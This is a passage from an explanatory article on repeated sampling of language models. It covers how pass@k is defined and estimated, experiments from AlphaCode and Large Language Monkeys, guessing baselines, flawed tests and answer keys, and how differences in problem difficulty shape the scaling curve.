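# Repeated parallel sampling of language models: how success grows with the number of attempts and where it levels off

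## What repeated sampling is and how pass@k is measured

Repeated sampling means running a language model many times on the same problem, with the same prompt, in the hope that at least one run gets it right. It works because the model's answers vary between runs. One run may produce a broken program and the next a working one, and for some kinds of problem a computer can check whether an answer is correct with very little computation.

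Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of repeated sampling in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short Python programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, automatic checks that compare a program's output with the correct output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working program for 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

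A jump of that size raises two questions. The first is how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of runs and where it levels off. The second is how much of that growth carries over to the single answer a user receives, since having a correct answer among 100 doesn't mean knowing which one it is.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula with a temperature t in it, a device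 they trace to a 1985 paper:

P(token i) = exp(u_i / t) / [exp(u_1 / t) + exp(u_2 / t) + … + exp(u_V / t)]

Here u_i is the score of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. A small t stretches the gaps between scores and a large t shrinks them.

An invented model with a vocabulary of three words is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is". It has learned a common mistake, so it gives Sydney a score of 2, Canberra 1 and Melbourne 0.

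| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. This model then returns Sydney on every run, and more runs don't help. At temperature 1, about a quarter of the runs return Canberra. If Canberra had the highest score, raising the temperature would make each run less likely to return it. The best temperature therefore depends on the number of runs, and Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures work better with more runs.

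In a real answer the effect compounds, because each token drawn changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. Two runs on the same programming prompt may differ only in a variable name, but Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that they may also differ in the whole algorithm.

Most systems sample from only part of the list of tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full list produces incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together make up a fair share of the draws. They proposed nucleus sampling (or top-p), which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p and rescales those probabilities. Chen and colleagues set p to 0.95. Plain softmax gives every possible text some chance, because the exponential function is never zero. A model that samples this way would therefore solve every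 problem given unlimited runs, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys*. Nucleus sampling removes that guarantee. With a limited number of runs, success depends on how large the chance of a correct answer is.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The outputs differ because a server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which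 changes the rounding. With code that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The variation at temperature 0 is far too small to rely on for producing varied attempts.

Some recent models don't let users change the sampling temperature. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation page. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message a customer got after requesting 0.1, which said that only the default value of 1 works.

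### Attempts, verifiers and the answer returned

An attempt, or sample, is one complete, independent run of a model on a problem. For a school mathematics question, an attempt is one written solution. For an agent, a model that works through tools such as a code editor, it is the entire session. Brown and colleagues, for example, tested models on real bug reports from GitHub and counted the whole back-and-forth between model and tools as one attempt. Attempts are independent when none has access to another's result. This excludes methods in which the model reads its own failed try, or the error messages from running it, and then revises (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*).

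A verifier is anything that checks whether an attempt is correct. Unit tests do this for programs, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for formal mathematics. Another model can also serve as a verifier, but it is less reliable. For word problems with a numerical answer, researchers use the answer key, which is available for benchmarks but not for the problems users need solved.

With k for the number of attempts made at each problem, pass@k is the average, over a benchmark's problems, of the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues took the measure over from Kulal and colleagues (2019), and Brown and colleagues call it coverage. Selected accuracy is how often the single answer chosen from the k attempts, without access to the answer key, is correct. There are two common ways of choosing. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the answer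 that occurs most often among the attempts. Best-of-N returns the attempt that a scoring model rates highest. (Some papers write "best-of-N" when they mean pass@k, which is unfortunate, since the gap between those two quantities is half the subject.)

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance and picks an attempt that passes if there is one. A user who wants a Lean proof can do the same by running the checker on every attempt and keeping one that passes. For a user who has no such checker, such as someone who wants legal advice or the answer to a word problem, pass@k is only an upper limit on the chance of getting a correct answer, because a selection method can't return a correct answer that is not among the attempts and may fail to pick one that is.

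In the Codex experiments, Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one worked for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers had to submit one of the 100 programs without running the tests, their best simple rule was to choose the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. This solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points over a single attempt out of a possible 40. Choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Better selection methods exist, but Brown and colleagues found that the success rates of majority voting and scoring models also level off while pass@k keeps rising.

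### The formula for one problem

Let p be the single-attempt success rate, the chance that one attempt at a given problem is correct. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

pass@k for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and it takes 44 attempts to reach 99%. Each further attempt helps only when all the earlier ones failed, so the gains shrink. The first attempt adds 10 percentage points, the second 9, and the tenth a little under 4. Harder problems need proportionally more attempts. Reaching 99% takes 459 attempts at p = 0.01 and roughly 4,600 at p = 0.001.

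A benchmark is a mixture of such problems, and here the order of operations matters. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems for which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treated as a tiny benchmark, they give:

| Single-attempt success rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | about 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
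| Average (pass@k) | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The formula applies to each problem separately, and its results have to be averaged afterwards. Putting the average success rate, 0.358, into the formula gives 98.8% for ten attempts, but the true value is 63.1%.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The value of p is unknown, so an evaluator must estimate pass@k from the number of attempts at a problem, n, and the number that were correct, c. The obvious method, which Kulal and colleagues used, is to make k attempts at each problem and report the fraction of problems with at least one success. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or no.

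Chen and colleagues make more attempts than k (they used n = 200 for values of k up to 100) and calculate, for each problem,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Any k of the n attempts are a fair trial of "k attempts at this problem", so the score of any one group is right on average, and the formula is the mean score over all the groups.

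Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them use only the six failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. With 200 attempts the counts become very large, so in practice software multiplies the terms (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the product from 1. In the example, n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, which gives 1 − (3/7)(4/8) = 0.786.

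The naive alternative is to estimate p as c/n and use the one-problem formula. It gives 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.684 for the same data. Which number is better? A single case cannot settle it. If p happened to be exactly 0.25, the naive figure would be spot on and the other too high. But the evaluator does not get to see two successes every time. Here is what eight attempts produce when p really is 0.25 and the true pass@4 is therefore 0.684:

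| Correct attempts out of 8 | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.786 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 0.929 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| 5 or more | 2.7% | 1 | 0.980 or more |
| Average | | 0.684 | 0.607 |

The naive estimate is nearly 8 points too low on average because the errors from getting too few and too many successes do not cancel out. With one success instead of the expected two, the naive formula overstates the chance of four straight failures by 27 points, but with three it understates that chance by only 16. In Chen and colleagues' explanation, the naive formula is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the pool of n and putting each one back, so the same failure can be counted twice.

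The bias shrinks as n grows, so two laboratories testing the same model would report different scores if one made more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show the bias. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) report it for the average of pass@k over all values of k up to a limit, and they recommend the unbiased formula whenever there are at least k attempts per problem.

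It is also easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmarks for coding agents set n to the number of unit tests in a single submission and c to the number of tests passed. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests on its one try then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, though neither has produced a working program. On simulated agents, the mistaken version produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct one produced 0.00 to 0.12. Because the researchers built both the agents and the benchmark themselves, this shows how large the error can be, but not how many published rankings contain it.

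The unbiased formula works only when the number of attempts n is at least k, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller. Measuring pass@10,000 directly therefore takes at least 10,000 attempts at every problem, and Brown and colleagues made exactly that many on four of their five benchmarks.

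## Sampling experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Two years before Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem, researchers at DeepMind made up to a million with AlphaCode, a system that wrote programs for online programming contests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) described it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*.

### AlphaCode and a million programs per problem

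A contest problem consists of a long description, one or two worked examples and a set of hidden tests. Contestants can submit several programs but are penalized for each wrong one. To copy those conditions, the researchers limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, however many programs it generated.

The system cut a million programs down to ten in two steps. It first ran every program on the worked examples and discarded those that failed, which removed more than 99% of the programs but could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote extra test inputs. The system ran the remaining programs on these inputs, grouped the ones that gave identical outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This works better than picking at random, perhaps because correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

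These are the shares of 117 validation problems solved within ten submissions. The number in each model's name is how many parameters (the values that training adjusts) it has, in billions (B).

| Programs generated per problem | 9B model | 41B model | 41B model with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
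| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Li and colleagues found that pass@k grew roughly log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts added about the same number of percentage points. Gains in the ten-submission score shrank slightly as attempts increased. For the 41B model without grouping, the three tenfold increases added 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points. If the last step is any guide, gaining about three more points would take ten million programs per problem.

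Much of the gain depended on filtering. When the researchers drew the ten submissions at random from the unfiltered pool, generating more programs did not raise the score. Even with filtering and grouping, the score remained well below pass@k. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode finished on average within the top 54.3% of participants. Without the limit of ten submissions, it reached the top 48.8%, using an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

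### Five benchmarks, ordinary models

AlphaCode was a specialised system, and its attempts did not all start from the same prompt, because the researchers varied the programming language, topic tags and difficulty rating to get more variety. Brown and colleagues used publicly available models and kept the prompt for each problem fixed, so any variety came from random sampling alone. They covered five benchmarks:

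| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Attempts at each | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Theorems to prove in Lean | 130 | 10,000 | Lean proof checker |
| CodeContests | Contest programming, from the AlphaCode team's dataset | 140 | 10,000 | Input-output tests |
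| SWE-bench Lite | Real bug reports from GitHub | 300 | 250 | The repository's unit tests |

They ran two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the first four. The code repositories in SWE-bench Lite were too long for those models, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with Moatless Tools, open-source software that lets a model search and edit a repository, and stopped at 250 attempts to save money. On MATH and CodeContests they added eleven more models, including Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B and eight models from the Pythia research family, the smallest of which has 70 million parameters.

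| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

Gemma's 300-fold increase comes from few problems. The 7.1% figure means it solved ten of the 140 problems, and a success rate of 0.02% means that roughly 300 of the 1.4 million programs were correct.

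The Pythia models together produced 11.2 million programs for CodeContests, and none passed. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training. These problems are unreachable for the Pythia models, meaning that the single-attempt success rate is zero or too small to matter at any practical number of attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every benchmark when each model had one attempt, but all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the 56% also beat the best published single-attempt result at the time, which was 43%. That record had risen to 55% by the time of *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the work. Models have improved so much since then that the 2024 experiment is now useful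 mainly for showing how success grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer and more realistic tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

### The fitted curve and where it fails

Brown and colleagues found that a formula with two adjustable numbers, a and b, describes most of their curves:

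pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^b)

They took the form from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had used it to relate coding performance to the amount of training computation. In their published fits, a and b are both negative. With one attempt, k^b equals 1, so the formula gives exp(a). As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and pass@k climbs towards 100%, faster when b is more negative.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fitted values are a = −1.33 and b = −0.43 on MATH, and a = −3.88 and b = −0.11 on CodeContests. Putting those into the formula gives:

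| Attempts | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 24.4% |

The measured values on MATH were 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000, so the fit is good. Neither column is log-linear, though. On MATH the gain from each tenfold increase falls from 35 points to 4, and on CodeContests it rises from 3 points to 8. On a logarithmic axis the formula traces an S. Setting its second derivative with respect to log k to zero shows that the S is steepest where a · k^b = −1, which is where pass@k equals 1/e, or about 37%. A benchmark on which the model starts low and ends somewhat past that level produces a curve that looks straight for a long way. (Why a benchmark produces such a curve at all depends on how the success rates of its problems are spread.)

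Brown puts the average error of the fit across all models and benchmarks at about one percentage point. The exception is MiniF2F-MATH, where the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct differs from the measured curve by 3 points on average, and a curve fitted only to the first 100 attempts was off by 19 points at 10,000 attempts.

A more basic limitation is that, with negative a and b, the formula always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a benchmark includes problems the model can never solve, its success rate levels off below 100%, which the formula cannot reproduce. The good fits up to 10,000 attempts are therefore weak evidence about the success rate at a million.

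Models from the same family produced S-curves of about the same steepness, shifted sideways. On CodeContests, b is −0.11 for both Llama 3 models, while a is −3.88 for the 8B model and −2.52 for the 70B model. When two models have the same b, the one with the lower a needs a constant multiple of the other's attempts to reach any given score. Here the multiple is (3.88/2.52)^(1/0.11), so the 8B model needs about 50 times as many attempts as the 70B model.

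This result can be reconciled with AlphaCode, where larger models had steeper lines, if the curves are S-shaped. At the same number of attempts, a better model is further along its curve, and the curve gets steeper until the success rate reaches 37%. AlphaCode's ten-submission scores were all below 37%.

### What the extra attempts cost

For the Llama 3 models, Brown and colleagues replotted pass@k against the total number of arithmetic operations. For the same amount of computation, the 8B model always did better than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

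The fitted curves explain this. The 70B model has nearly nine times as many parameters, so each token takes about nine times as much computation. On MATH, the 8B model needs only four or five times as many attempts to match the 70B model at up to 100 attempts, so it uses less computation overall. On CodeContests, it needs 50 times as many, so it uses much more.

They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using what the companies charged in June 2024 and the same Moatless Tools software for every model:

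| Model | Attempts per problem | Price per attempt | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts from DeepSeek have a higher success rate than one from Claude, 29.6% against 26.7%, at less than a third of the price. But the 29.6% is pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer with a new bug report doesn't have those tests and would have to find the working fix some other way. Choosing one of the five at random would succeed 15.9% of the time.

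### A 7B model with eight attempts against a 32B model with one

A more recent experiment deals with this problem by selecting one of the small model's answers. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for programming. For each task, they had a small model write eight programs and ran them on visible tests. Among the programs that passed, they returned the one with the highest average log-probability, then checked it with separate hidden tests. The scores therefore measure the accuracy of the selected program, not pass@k.

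| Model and attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, eight attempts | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7B, eight attempts | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 14B, eight attempts | 79.4% | 89.5% | 33.9% | 66.3% |
| 32B, one attempt | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

The 7B model tied with the 32B model on MBPP+, was barely ahead on LiveCodeBench and was clearly ahead on the other two benchmarks. It needed about 4.3 times less memory, finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster and used 1.3 to 6.7 times less energy on an Nvidia B200 chip.

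Eight parallel attempts by a small model can be faster than one attempt by a larger model. When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Parallel attempts can share each read, so on MBPP+ eight attempts took the 7B model only 1.73 times as long as one. The advantage shrinks on a busy server, where other people's requests already fill the idle capacity. It also depends on the device. On two Apple laptop chips, the 7B model matched a 14B model within four attempts on every benchmark and was faster each time, but a 3B model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, where it was slower and used more energy.

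Extra attempts make up for a small model's unreliability, but they don't help with problems it cannot solve. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model trails the 32B model by 8.7 points on the first attempt, but after 50 attempts each, the share of tasks with at least one correct program differs by only 1.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, the gap after 50 attempts is still 5.7 points. Galanti and colleagues also made 500 attempts per task, and 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks still had no correct program. By contrast, compressing a 27B model to one bit per parameter lowered its first-attempt success rate by 2.2 to 8.3 points but changed the share of tasks solved within 50 attempts by at most 1.5 points. Two to four attempts were enough to make up the loss.

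The comparison still favors the small model in one respect, because the 32B model gets only one attempt. With eight attempts each, the 14B model beats the 7B model on all four benchmarks, so a 32B model with eight attempts would very likely do better still. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim about devices that cannot hold the large model.

The result also depends on the quality of the tests. When a compressed 7B model had to write its own tests, its BigCodeBench score after 50 attempts fell from 67.9% to 53.5%, below the 32B model's 56.6% with a single attempt. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the tests it wrote. On the other three benchmarks, its score stayed within two points of the 32B model's.

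### How much of the gain is guessing

Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH looks suspicious for such a small model. Most MATH answers are short, and many are small whole numbers, so a model that produces 10,000 answers may hit the right one by chance.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this with a baseline that doesn't use the question. They counted how often each answer occurs in MATH's training problems and guessed in order of frequency, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. On the same 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used, the first 1,000 guesses included the right answer to 73% of the problems. Pythia-160M had reached 57% with 10,000 attempts.

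To show what a model adds, they rescaled pass@k so that the list scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

(model's pass@k − list's pass@k) / (1 − list's pass@k)

Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, which gives (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. The same calculation gives a negative value for all eight Pythia models.

They also tried a mixture of ten real attempts followed by guesses from the list. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ten attempts and 990 guesses reached 91%, six points below 1,000 real attempts. For the 8B model, the mixture matched real sampling at k = 100 (83% each) and was seven points below it at k = 1,000. Almost all of the model's contribution came from its first ten attempts.

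A model that loses to the list is not necessarily guessing, because the list never repeats itself, whereas a model may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times. Yona and colleagues point out that a sampling method designed for variety might do better. Reading the reasoning gives better evidence. Yona and colleagues looked at ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. Ten is a small sample, but Brown's thesis has a larger one for stronger models. Among correct MATH answers from the two Llama models, the reasoning was sound in only 21 of 63 on problems where the model succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with all 20 on problems where it succeeded more than half the time.

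The additional MATH problems solved through thousands of extra attempts are the ones that a model rarely gets right. Most of the rise at the far right of the MATH curve probably comes from correct answers reached by luck.

The criticism applies to tasks with short answers from a small pool. It is even stronger for EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions such as which position a footballer plays, where the list eventually overtook every model tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. GSM8K also has short numerical answers, but about ten attempts are enough for a high score, and more than 90% of the 105 correct Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers that Brown and colleagues checked had valid reasoning.

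Guessing does not explain the results on MiniF2F-MATH, CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite, because no list of common answers contains a Lean proof or a working bug fix, and the verifier checks the whole solution. Li and colleagues had also removed contest problems that a program could pass by always printing the same thing. The Pythia results are consistent with this, since the models did well on MATH, where a number is enough, and solved nothing on CodeContests, though their lack of training on code would also explain the zeros. Yona and colleagues expect guessing to matter for some open-ended questions, such as which land mammal has the longest tail, where naming mammals one after another could lead to "giraffe".

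### Errors in tests and answer keys

Tests are the weak point in grading programs because they can accept a wrong program, which inflates pass@k, or reject a correct one, which lowers it.

Each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong program to be accepted. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a wrong program that passes the tests, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and the problem then counts as solved. Li and colleagues measured how common this is by reading one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a 1B model had "solved". The program was wrong for 30% of problems on HumanEval, 60% on the APPS benchmark and 62% on their own raw data. So Codex's 70.2% on HumanEval with 100 attempts probably includes some wrong programs.

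To fix their own dataset, they generated new tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, keeping an input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to 204, and the rate of wrong acceptances fell to 4%.

The new tests also reject some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 problems with such programs in Python, 35 had at least one that failed. Some of the changed inputs break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number. Other problems have several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. *CodeContests+* (2025), a later attempt to build better tests for the same problems, also reports a large number of incorrect test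 cases in the original. On such problems, a model that writes a correct program every time may still need many attempts before one happens to pass the tests, so pass@k can rise with k for reasons that have little to do with finding a solution.

Brown and colleagues found that 34 problems in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) have tests that give different results on different runs. For 30 of them, even the official fix sometimes failed. Two of the tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that doesn't sort its output passes only when the order happens to match. For all 34 problems, they ran the tests eleven times and took the majority result. Excluding these problems gave the same trend.

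One error that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found had created a false plateau. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 127 of 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts, which looks like a limit of the model. In the remaining problem, a man bets on three horse races and loses an average of $3.50 per race, but the answer key mistakenly says $3 because of an arithmetic slip. The smaller 8B model answered $3 in some of its attempts and was wrongly credited with solving the problem. They removed the problem from *Monkey Business*, their public release of the samples.

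Human checking has not removed these errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers selected from the larger SWE-bench to exclude bad tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI found flawed tests that reject working fixes in at least 59.4% of the audited problems. More attempts may not help on these problems, about 82 in total or 16% of the benchmark, however good the model is.

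The same benchmark's tests also let wrong fixes through. SWE-ABS, a method for strengthening the tests, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The fixes came from the top 30 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 changed rank under the stronger tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a model to search for inputs on which an accepted fix behaves differently from the official one, and overturned 26.8% of accepted fixes this way. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because a fix can differ from the official one and still be right. Before their main test, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they required details of the official fix.

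## Why the curve for a whole benchmark rises so slowly

These curves rise slowly because some problems are much harder for the model than others, and perfect tests and answer keys would not make the curves rise much faster. In Brown and colleagues' test on 128 MATH problems, Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt per problem. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, it would solve 93% with 1,000 attempts at each and practically all with 10,000. It actually solved 57% with 10,000.

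Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues describe this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts. The corresponding quantity for a whole benchmark, 1 − pass@k, falls far more slowly.

The two facts are consistent because problems differ in difficulty. The first attempts solve the easy problems, so the ones still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard, and further attempts solve them at a lower rate. How slowly the average rises then depends on how many hard problems there are and how hard they are.

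### Pass@k as the share of problems above 1/k

Let f(p) be the density of success rates on a benchmark, meaning that the area under f between two values of p is the share of problems with success rates between them. Averaging the one-problem formula over all problems gives

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with the integral running from p = 0 to p = 1.

For a large k, the chance of solving a problem depends almost entirely on how its success rate compares with 1/k:

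| Success rate of the problem | Chance of at least one success in k attempts |
|---|---|
| 10/k | over 99.9% |
| 3/k | 95% |
| 1/k | 63% |
| 0.1/k | 10% |
| 0.01/k | 1% |

With k attempts, a model solves nearly every problem whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k and almost none whose rate is well below it. Pass@k is therefore close to the share of problems whose success rate is above about 1/k.

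Going from k to 10k attempts lowers that threshold, about 1/k, by a factor of ten, and pass@k rises by roughly the share of problems whose success rates lie between the old and new thresholds. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is therefore steep where many problems have success rates near 1/k and flat where few do. For example, the fitted CodeContests curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct climbs from 16.3% at 1,000 attempts to 24.4% at 10,000, so roughly 8% of the problems must have success rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

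This also explains why Brown and colleagues found S-curves of the same steepness within a model family. If a better model multiplied every small success rate by 50, its curve would have the same shape but reach each score with a fiftieth of the attempts.

### A worked example, with and without unreachable problems

In a hypothetical benchmark, the problems have success rates p spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 1. A fifth of the problems have p between 0.1 and 1, a fifth between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on. The density is f(p) = 1/(11.5p), where 11.5 is the natural logarithm of 100,000.

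The integral has a neat answer here. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k equals p times the sum 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1), the p in the density cancels, and integrating term by term gives

pass@k ≈ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / 11.5

as long as k stays well below 100,000. The sum grows like the logarithm of k, which is why the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The last column of this table shows what happens when 40% of the problems are unreachable and the other 60% have the same even spread.

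| Attempts (k) | Share of problems with p above 1/k | Pass@k | Pass@k with 40% unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 25.4% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 40% | 45.0% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 64.9% | 39.0% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 84.2% | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98.1% | 58.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100.0% | 60.0% |

In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points because another fifth of the problems become likely to be solved. Pass@k is about five points higher than the share in the second column because some problems slightly below the threshold also get solved. Each additional 100 attempts solves fewer new problems, even though the line looks straight on a logarithmic axis. Pass@k rises by 6 points between 100 and 200 attempts, but by less than a tenth of a point between 10,000 and 10,100.

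Problems the model cannot solve scale the whole curve down, so it rises by only 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts and levels off at 60%. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result that as the number of attempts k grows, pass@k approaches 1 minus the share of problems with a success rate of exactly zero.

No number of failed attempts can show that a success rate is exactly zero. If 10,000 attempts at a problem all fail, its success rate is probably below 0.0003, because at that rate all 10,000 would fail only 5% of the time. It could be 0.0001, one in a billion, or zero. After 500 failures the same bound is 0.006, so the 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks still unsolved after 500 attempts in Galanti and colleagues' experiments may include many that a few thousand more attempts would solve.

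A flat stretch in the curve around k attempts means that few problems have success rates near 1/k. If a second group of problems had success rates around one in a billion, the curve would stay flat through several tenfold increases in k and then start rising again. Reaching that rise would take more attempts than anyone would run, so for most purposes those problems are unreachable. Some plateaus have nothing to do with the model, such as the one caused by a wrong answer key for a GSM8K problem.

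### The two theorems about the end of the curve

An even logarithmic spread is only one possibility. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out in general how the last part of the curve, where pass@k is close to its limit, depends on the density of problems near p = 0.

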